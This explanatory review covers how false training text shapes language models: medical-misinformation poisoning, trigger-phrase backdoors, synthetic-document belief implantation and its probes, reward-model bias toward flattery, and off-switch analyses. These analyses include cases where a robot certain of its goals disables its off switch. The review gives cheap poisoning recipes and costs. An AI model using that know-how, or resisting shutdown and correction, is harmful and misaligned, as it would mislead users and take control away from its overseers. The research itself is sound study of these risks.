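| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers in the text | 96.4–99.0% |

Krestnikov ran the two- and three-digit versions only at 418 and 474 million parameters. The formula in the second row is as rigid as the one-digit rule, but no model learned it, so its errors had the same effect as random ones. By comparison, the correct answer got 49.3 to 50.7 percent at these sizes when there was a single false rule.

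On one-digit problems, the 474-million-parameter model still favoured the correct answer over the wrong answer that the rule picked, by about 65 percent to 35. This doesn't show that the model adopted the false system. If the averages held for a single problem, the model would give roughly 43 percent to the correct answer, 24 percent to the rule's wrong answer, and the remaining third to other wrong answers. That could mean that the model shifted partly towards the false system, or that it became less confident in its arithmetic. Krestnikov could not tell which, having kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models.

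Even a model with 3.08 billion parameters is far smaller than the models companies sell, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those. The advantage against random errors may also depend on the network's design, since a 413-million-parameter model with an older design barely showed it. The experiments cover only pretraining, so they cannot show what later training would remove.

The artificial text also leaves out most of what might help a larger model recognize falsehoods. A false rule for brackets contradicts little besides the correct solutions beside it, whereas a false claim about a drug can conflict with pharmacology, trial results and patients' accounts. A model might learn enough of this related material to give the claim a low probability. Style can also matter. Krestnikov deliberately kept it constant, but cites earlier work in which models followed the more formal of two conflicting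 texts.

### Medical misinformation in a realistic corpus

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added false medical claims to the Pile, a collection of text that developers commonly use to train language models. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5 percent of its documents. The researchers replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant material in one of the three fields with convincing misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered text repeated more misinformation on the chosen topics and produced more harmful statements about other medical subjects.

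The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001 percent of the training data. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that level. TechSpot reports that more than 7 percent of the resulting model's answers contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts. The two figures may be compatible, because the first is a share of all answers and includes errors that a model trained on unaltered text would also make, while the second is an increase.

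Misinformation that makes up one part in 100,000 of the training text can matter even if a model mostly reproduces frequencies, perhaps partly because what counts is its share of the text on the same topic. If 60 topics take up 4.5 percent of the documents, an average topic takes up 0.075 percent. Misinformation amounting to 0.001 percent of the whole collection, all on one such topic, would be about one part in 75 of the training text on that topic. The share would be higher for a rarer topic.

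The altered models scored about as well as unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried. A benchmark can reveal a falsehood only if its questions cover it, so a model can pass a general medical exam while being wrong about a few treatments. TechSpot also reports that rewording the prompts and further training on instructions did not repair the damage.

The researchers wrote a program that finds medical terms in a model's output and checks the claimed relationships between them against a biomedical knowledge graph, a validated database of facts such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the program flagged 91.9 percent of the harmful output. This method depends on the quality of the database, and TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the standard index of medical research, includes treatments that better evidence has superseded.

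The researchers estimated that somebody could do the same to LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, with 40,000 generated articles costing less than 100 dollars in total. The estimate holds the articles' share of the training text at 0.001 percent, so the number of articles needed grows with the size of that text.

The number of malicious documents may matter more than their share of the training text, however. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 such documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Learning to respond to a trigger phrase is different from believing something false,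 because nothing else in the training text contradicts the response, whereas other text usually contradicts a false medical claim.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how a claim gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in early 2024 they published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that haven't yet been peer reviewed.

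The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake, which Osmanovic Thunström lists in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author, whose name translates as "the Lying Loser", worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, including its 50 patients. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab, and some of the funding supposedly came from the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

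By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, Smithsonian magazine reports, drawing on an article in *Nature*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers followed questions that named the disease, which make a wrong answer more likely because they assume the disease exists. Others followed questions that only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms in her own trials, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested the invented disease after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

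A chatbot can pick up a claim like this in two ways. Its model may have been trained on the documents, in which case the falsehood is stored in the parameters. Or the chatbot may search the web when somebody asks a question and summarise what it finds, in which case the model may contain nothing about the disease. Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment around Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training, but she also points out that current systems are connected to the internet and take in information as it appears.

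Neither account establishes whether a given answer came from web search or from training. Web search is the more likely source of the early answers, because the chatbots were repeating the claim within weeks or months of the first posts, which left little time to collect new text, train a model on it and release the model. Training is a more plausible source for later answers. A simple check would be to put the same questions to a model with its web search switched off, or to one whose training text was collected before 2024. If the model still described bixonimania, it must have learned of the disease from its training text or made up a description to fit the name.

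The preprint server has since taken both papers down, so a chatbot that searches the web should stop finding them there, but removing a page doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

The invented disease fooled people as well. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, included a reference to it. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the paper in November 2024. The editor-in-chief retracted it in March 2026, citing three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease" (*Retraction*, 2026). The authors disagreed with the decision.

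Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after measurements, and the citation came too late to explain the April 2024 answers. If she is right, the false claim reinforced itself, much as Oakland's patrol records did. The *Cureus* paper increased the number of sources for the claim, but they all traced back to the same invention.

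### A literature of successes

Text can also mislead when every statement in it is true, as the Oakland arrest records did. Scientists publish far more of their successes than of their failures. Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that language models trained on the published literature will learn a picture of science in which most experiments work.

The evidence for the imbalance is good. Lee cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the outcome of the study. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96 percent reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of the 71 registered reports. If 44 of every 100 studies really succeed and all 44 are published, then a 96 percent positive rate means that only about two of the 56 failures are published. The true rate of suppression may be lower,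 because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, and because some ordinary papers may have turned a failure into a success by changing the analysis. Another study Lee cites found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

Lee says that the paper does not test whether models pick up the imbalance. There is reason to doubt that they do, because scientific text also says a great deal about failure in general, such as the often repeated figure that more than 90 percent of drug candidates entering clinical trials are never approved. A model that had learned this figure and applied it could estimate a new drug's chances quite well even if nearly every trial report in its training text described a success. Lee also cites work in which adding failed chemical reactions to the training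 data improved a model's predictions. This shows that failures are informative in one narrow field, but not that general models are too optimistic.

To help answer the question, Lee proposes taking 200 to 500 completed trials from a public registry, giving several models only what was known when each trial began, and asking them to estimate its chance of success. Comparing the estimates with the recorded outcomes would show whether they were too high. High estimates could have other causes, such as post-training that rewards encouraging answers, so Lee also suggests comparing medical fields. If the published record is responsible, the estimates should be most inflated in the fields that publish the smallest share of their failures.

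## Do models reason from the false facts they have absorbed?

A model that has learned false claims about the invented disease bixonimania might only repeat its definition when asked. Or it might reason from those claims, and tell an office worker with sore eyes to change screens without naming the disease. The second error is harder to trace because the answer doesn't contain the false claim.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Believe It or Not* by deliberately training false facts into models. Researchers call such a fact an implanted belief if the model then acts as if it were true. They can compare the altered model with the original, which was not trained on the falsehood.

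### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

For each false fact, the researchers started from several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then generated a list of document types, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and wrote and revised examples of each. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, for roughly 80 dollars per fact.

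The researchers mixed these false documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents and put a marker at the top of each false one. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which could already act as an assistant, to predict the text. Without the marker and the web documents, the model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

They implanted 24 facts, usually one per model, and graded them by plausibility.

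| Grade | Facts | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square |

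The events in the first row are the easiest to implant and the least informative. The original model had no information about them and already often favoured the false version.

For comparison, the researchers tried two other methods. One put a persuasive statement of the false fact in the model's prompt. The other, called mechanistic editing, changed the parameters that seemed to store the true fact.

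### From an oven temperature to a bakery's budget

One of the egregious false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). In a variant of the method that used conversations instead of documents, one training text called 450°F an established standard, explained it by the chemistry of flavour, and cited a real baking textbook.

The researchers then gave the model requests that depended on the temperature. They had it write code for a smart oven to test whether it would use the fact in a task. They asked about safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens to test whether it would infer a consequence of the fact. They also asked for rough numerical estimates, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

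Estimating a bakery's yearly oven costs from a false baking temperature takes several steps of reasoning, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Suppose a bakery has ten ovens that cost 12,000 dollars each and would last 12 years at the true temperature of 350°F but only eight at the false one of 450°F. Replacing them would cost 10,000 dollars a year at the true temperature and 15,000 at the false one. A model that answers 15,000 has reasoned correctly from a false premise.

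Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the world. Models trained on the documents used the false facts in all three kinds of question, although less often in tasks when the fact was egregious. Models that had the fact in their prompt used it about as often. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. In the gravity example, the false law affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

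These scores exclude answers that the judge found ambiguous, including numerical estimates that didn't show whether the model had used the false fact or the true one. If 60 of 100 estimates were excluded for this reason, 30 used the false fact and 10 used the true one, the score would be 75 percent, even though only 30 of the 100 clearly used the false fact.

An answer can also cite a false fact without depending on it. One subtle falsehood was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked the models to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and finance. The trained model cited the invented research and estimated 66 million dollars. The prompted model also cited it but estimated 23 million, close to the 23.4 million from an edited model that did not use it. So the false fact may have had little to do with the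 trained model's higher estimate.

The variety of the documents mattered more for reasoning than for recall. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single account answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the fact. A model is therefore more likely to reason from a falsehood that appears in recipes, textbooks and news stories than from one that people copy word for word.

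Some attempts have had narrower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Their sentiment changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour in practical tasks stayed the same. The content may explain the difference. A model can use an oven temperature directly in a recipe or a program, but a critical view of factory farming doesn't specify what to do in a given task.

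### Challenge, debate and longer reasoning

A model that is only going along with a false fact should drop it when challenged. The researchers told models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The model with the Kansas claim in its prompt then correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, but the trained model still answered that it had passed by 52 percent to 48. Across the 24 facts, the warning reduced belief substantially in prompted models but only slightly in trained ones.

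Claude 4 Sonnet also argued against each model over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while trained models usually kept it and argued back with details from their training documents. The debate was a weaker test than it sounds, because in the Kansas exchange Claude mostly objected that such a narrow vote was unlikely to have led to an immediate abortion ban, rather than pointing out that the amendment lost. A coherent falsehood can survive that kind of objection because it doesn't contradict itself.

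Detailed outside evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true version, belief in the falsehood fell substantially. But the original model moved about as far towards the falsehood when the search returned the false account. The models seem to have deferred to the search results, which corrects an error only if those results are right.

Some of the implanted beliefs were inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked what was wrong with a passage stating the law, it identified the law as false.

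Qwen3-32B writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers tried four ways to make it reason longer or more rigorously, and none consistently reduced its belief in the false facts. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested more rigorous analysis, told the model to think for as long as a working day, or forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. They tested six facts, of which two were egregious, two were subtle and two were about events before the model's training data ended. In one answer about cakes, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as its answer.

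The model reversed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10 percent of cases. These reversals were usually from false to true when the false fact was egregious, and from true to false when it was more plausible. Reasoning draws on the same parameters that training has altered, so thinking for longer provides little independent check on the false facts.

The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model had begun to repeat itself. Models that can reason productively for longer might find more contradictions. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current training does not reward models for questioning their existing beliefs, but that future training might. Belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose as model size increased from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

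### Probes of the model's internal activity

A model could also act as if a claim were true while representing it internally as false. To look for this, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as their input. As a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A common kind of probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

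probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the weighted sum, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to statements they know to be true or false.

Slocum and colleagues fitted such a probe on 200 statements that put real people, companies and other entities in the right or wrong category. On the implanted facts, the probe mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods. But it did the same for facts supplied in the prompt, which models often abandoned under pressure. Passing the ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

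In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any pattern that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and also included 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, using answers labeled by whether they were actually true, and tested it on the topic left out.

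These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but they missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. On this test, the model represented the falsehoods they missed in the same way as truths.

Detecting an implanted fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The false documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on internal signals of whether something was normal or hypothetical, so it may have been detecting the documents' style. Researchers also had to know which facts were false to fit the probe, and nobody has that list for a model trained on the open web.

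### False facts supplied in the prompt

Training a separate model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing each document's fact in the slot above it, and then tested the model on new facts. They counted an answer as showing belief if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as the source.

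On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each fact came with 100 documents, so the amount of text grew with the number of facts. The variety of facts probably mattered more than the amount of text, since in a separate experiment with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

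The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets, where it rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 percent of the false facts, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases. It mostly followed the slot as an instruction.

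Push-back also weakened the effect. The trained Qwen3-8B still asserted the false fact in 47 percent of conversations after a user told it twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. However, models trained on one particular fact kept asserting it more often than either.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten strongest at each layer. Just after a false fact in the slot, the original model averaged 0.53 such terms and the trained model 0.01. When the researchers put other false statements elsewhere in the prompt, the trained model's count was about 0.3, compared with almost zero for the same statements in the slot. The trained model may treat the contents of the slot as known, or may only have stopped checking them.

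### Why training on a measure of belief spoils it

The trained model sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer, which suggested compliance more than belief. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added a training stage that rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the slot or the prompt. This reward was almost the same as their measure of belief.

Suppose that a model uses a false fact in 100 answers. In 50 of them it treats the fact as its own knowledge and never mentions the prompt. In the other 50 it is following the prompt, and it mentions this in 40. The measure counts the 60 answers that don't mention the prompt as belief, and it is right about 50 of them, or 83 percent. If training then teaches the model never to mention the prompt, the measure rises from 60 to 100 even though the model's beliefs have not changed, and its accuracy falls to 50 percent.

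Some of the early attempts failed in a similar way. In one, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered, so there was little text in which it could mention the prompt. The final version guarded against this and also did somewhat better on a test that the reward did not use directly. It kept the false fact after two rebuttals in 55 percent of conversations, compared with 47. That gain is better evidence of belief than the score it was trained on, though a model that has learned to sound certain might also defend the false fact for longer.

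### What "belief" means here

None of these experiments requires a model to have experiences or convictions like a person's. Slocum and colleagues define the depth of a belief by whether the model applies the claim in related contexts, keeps it under challenge, and represents it internally much as it represents things it learned in ordinary training. A claim can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the gravity model applied its false law but rejected it when asked to criticise it, so the question of whether it "really" believed the law may have no yes-or-no answer.

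Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such cases are hard to settle. When they told Google's Gemini model in its prompt that it was Qwen, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. When the prompt instead put it in an implausible scenario, such as being a secret agent guarding a bunker under the White House, the same request almost always made it drop the role. A prompt can therefore change what a model believes or only start it role-playing, and its first answers may look the same either way. Smith and colleagues argue that training a model to behave in a certain way does not remove the problem, because researchers still have to work out what the trained model believes.

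A model that believes a false recipe and one that is only pretending to can both set a smart oven to 450°F and burn the cake, but pretending is easier to stop. In one comparison, a model told to pretend that a fact was true often abandoned it when a wrong answer would have caused real harm. Models trained on the documents were much more likely to keep it, at least for subtle facts and past events.

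The experiments show that a model can reason from a falsehood it has absorbed, but not how many falsehoods an ordinary model has absorbed this deeply. The false documents in the experiments all agreed with one another and made up half of the final training text, whereas a falsehood on the web is scattered among trillions of tokens, often beside its correction.

### Why some falsehoods take hold

Plausibility was the main limit on what the models absorbed. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most measures of belief. The model's own plausibility ratings for each claim predicted the results less well.

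Models also needed more varied text to absorb egregious false facts than plausible ones. When the researchers trained models on 2,000 distinct documents repeated many times instead of 40,000 different ones, belief in a false claim about a programming custom fell from 80 to 50 percent, while belief in more plausible facts fell only a little. When given full accounts of both the true and the false versions, models trained on egregious facts did not reliably choose the false one.

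A likely explanation is that some false claims conflict with more of what the model has learned than others do. An inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with planetary orbits, satellite paths and many worked physics problems. A false result for the Kansas vote conflicts with some news reports and little else. Documents that consistently repeat a false claim can outweigh a few contradictions more easily than thousands. Similarly, coherent errors in training text are harder to overcome than random ones.

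Warnings gave much less protection. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the untrue parts. Both versions reduced belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. The bixonimania papers contained a similar admission. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones also made no clear difference.

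Training on one falsehood can also make a model worse at recognising others. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models, each trained on a single false fact, whether made-up things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. On average the models gave them a 34 percent chance of being real, compared with 0.8 percent for the original model. The models remained much better at recognising that famous fictions such as Hogwarts were not real, because they had plenty of other information about them. There is no such information to contradict claims about an invented mineral, or new false claims about a rare disease or an obscure drug.

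## What if the false premise concerns what people want?

Measuring the paths of satellites can expose a false law of gravity, but nobody can measure what a person wants so directly. A system has to infer it from what the person does, such as which answers they rate highly or which orders they give. That inference requires an assumption about how people turn their wants into choices. If the assumption is false, the system can record every choice accurately and still work towards something the person doesn't want.

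### From choices to scores

In post-training, developers often show evaluators two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, to these comparisons, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The link between scores and choices usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

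Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy and not "an absolute measurement device", with the score standing for whatever aspects of the answers the evaluators were responding to.

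Suppose that evaluators compare a confident wrong answer with a cautious correct one and prefer the wrong one 70 percent of the time. Solving the formula for the difference gives

r(wrong) − r(correct) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

The 95 percent interval for this difference runs from about 0.42 to 1.28 after 100 comparisons, and from 0.80 to 0.89 after 10,000. If the evaluators want correct answers, the difference should be negative, and more comparisons only make the wrong figure more precise. Training then makes the error worse, because a language model that simply maximised the score would give the wrong answer every time, even though three in ten evaluators had rejected it. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, which reduces the effect.

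The 70 percent figure is invented, but the direction is plausible. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without measuring it, that evaluators often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which reward models favoured overconfidence and agreement with the user, and in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers.

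Some of these errors come from fitting the reward model rather than from the evaluators. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges. The models had copied people's preference for agreeable answers at about the same strength, but they favoured jargon and vague statements considerably more than people did.

Even a small bias in evaluators' choices affects the scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how evaluators' state while working might shift their choices. In its example, a preference moves from 50 to 53 percent, which corresponds to a difference of 0.12 in the score. Evaluators who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, so hiring more of them would not average it out.

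The formula also treats all evaluators as one person. A 70 percent preference could mean that every evaluator picks the confident answer seven times in ten, or that seven evaluators in ten always pick it and the rest never do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that recovering such differences between evaluators requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons of two. People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

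### The same behaviour, opposite goals

Someone who knew that the evaluators wanted correct answers but were mistaking confidence for correctness could allow for the mistake. The evaluators' choices alone do not reveal it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour.

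They divide a person into two parts. The reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour. For an evaluator who always picks the confident wrong answer, they include these:

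| What the evaluator wants | How the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Mistakes confidence for correctness |
| Confident answers | Always picks what they want |
| Cautious answers | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| Wrong answers | Chooses as if they wanted correct ones, and mistakes confidence for correctness |

Watching the evaluator for longer would not help. The proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the evaluator would do in every situation, and even then any reward function fits that behavior, given a suitable planner.

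Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour. Adding "and the person wants whatever they do" takes only a little more code, so this explanation is close to the shortest possible. The same is true of the explanations in the third and fourth rows. Reversing both a person's goal and their planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the first and last rows are about equally simple.

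The realistic explanation is probably longer than the crude ones. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and they do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a buyer's wants and mistakes would have to specify the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, which is the last step of their argument, but they do not prove it. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language, and someone who already knew the realistic explanation could design a language in which it is the shortest.

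People often work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these did not come from observing behaviour alone. A developer could assume, for example, that an evaluator's choice after checking a reference book shows their wishes better than their first impression does. That assumption is sensible and would correct the scores in the example, but if it were false, the developer could not discover this from any record of choices.

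### Which wrong models of people do the most harm?

In practice, every system of this kind assumes some planner. A common choice is noisy rationality, in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The Bradley–Terry model is the version for two options. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models are wrong in most applications, so it matters which modeling errors a system can tolerate.

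Misjudging the amount of noise is fairly harmless. If developers assume that the evaluators are twice as erratic as they thought, the difference of 0.85 becomes 1.69. Every other difference doubles too, so the ranking of the answers stays the same.

Mistaking a bias for noise is much worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person on a grid who plans only a few steps ahead, and so heads for a nearby reward instead of a larger one farther away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed the robot's inferences far more than the person's irrationality did. When the robot had the right model, some kinds of irrationality even improved its inferences.

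Developers will never have a perfect model of people, so they would like to know whether a nearly right one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached two conclusions. For tasks with continuous actions, they proved that a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the system to a wildly wrong reward function. The proof needs a person whose bias falls on precisely the actions that happen to be in the data, which they consider unlikely. Under a further condition, they found a reassuring limit:

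average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that determines where a misspecified model settles, and c is a constant that depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit. The condition requires, roughly, that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes that choice more likely. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but the limit held in their simulations of several natural biases.

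They also tested it on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from the way people flew. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which would mislead a system designed for expert pilots. As the researchers made the system's model of the pilot less like an expert and closer to the real players, its error in locating the pad fell, and a small flaw in the model never caused a large error.

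In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error as a numerical distance between reward functions. A reward of 0.001 points per coin is numerically close to a penalty of 0.001 points per coin, but the first leads a system to collect coins and the second to avoid them. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all courses of action identically, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated.

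On this measure, noisy rationality tolerates any error in the noise level. But if the system is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5.

A tiny error in the discount can matter. Suppose a system assumes that people value a point next year at 0.96 of a point today, when the true figure is 0.95. Someone's behaviour fits a reward function in which an action is worth nothing, but it fits equally well if the action loses 960 points now and gains 1,000 next year, because at 0.96 the two amounts cancel. At the true rate, the action has a net loss of 10 points, which could outweigh everything the person really cares about in that choice. With larger amounts, the loss grows without limit.

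These results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask what could go wrong across all possible reward functions, while the system in Lunar Lander had to find only one number, the position of the pad. A system that considers few reward functions has less room for such errors. Skalse and Abate mention narrowing the set as a possible remedy but point out that it must still include the true reward function. Leaving that function out would give it a prior of zero.

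### Why uncertainty can make a system accept an off switch

A system that is wrong about people's wishes would do less harm if people could stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system that tries to serve a person has reason to let them switch it off. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth U to the person, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

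The robot doesn't know U, but a rational person allows the action only if U is above zero. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without the person's help, the best the robot can do is act if U is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise. The gain from deferring is

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The table works this out for three beliefs. The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong decision one time in five.

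| Robot's belief about U | Value of deciding alone | Value of deferring | Gain | Gain if the person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −10, equally likely | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| +10 with 90% probability, otherwise −10 | 8 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 0 | −2 |

If the person is rational, the robot's gain from keeping its off switch is never negative. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what the person wants, and a robot that is certain has no reason to keep the switch. If the person sometimes errs, even a robot that is 90 percent sure does better, by its own estimate, to disable the switch. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

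*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later generalized the game by solving it for any belief and any pattern of human error. Using other models of human limitations, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon confirmed in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. As the table shows, this uncertainty is necessary but may not be enough.

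Designers cannot simply make a robot as unsure as possible, because it would have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

### When the robot is uncertain about the wrong thing

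The table uses the robot's own beliefs. If U is really −10 and the robot is certain that it is +10, the robot calculates a gain of zero and the person loses 10 points. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built examples in which a programming error has this effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 point. A risky action is worth 2 points to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and the robot is properly uncertain about which kind of person it serves. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates +54 where it should calculate −50. A faulty robot therefore calculates that the risky action is better for both kinds of person, so no order from the person can change its choice.

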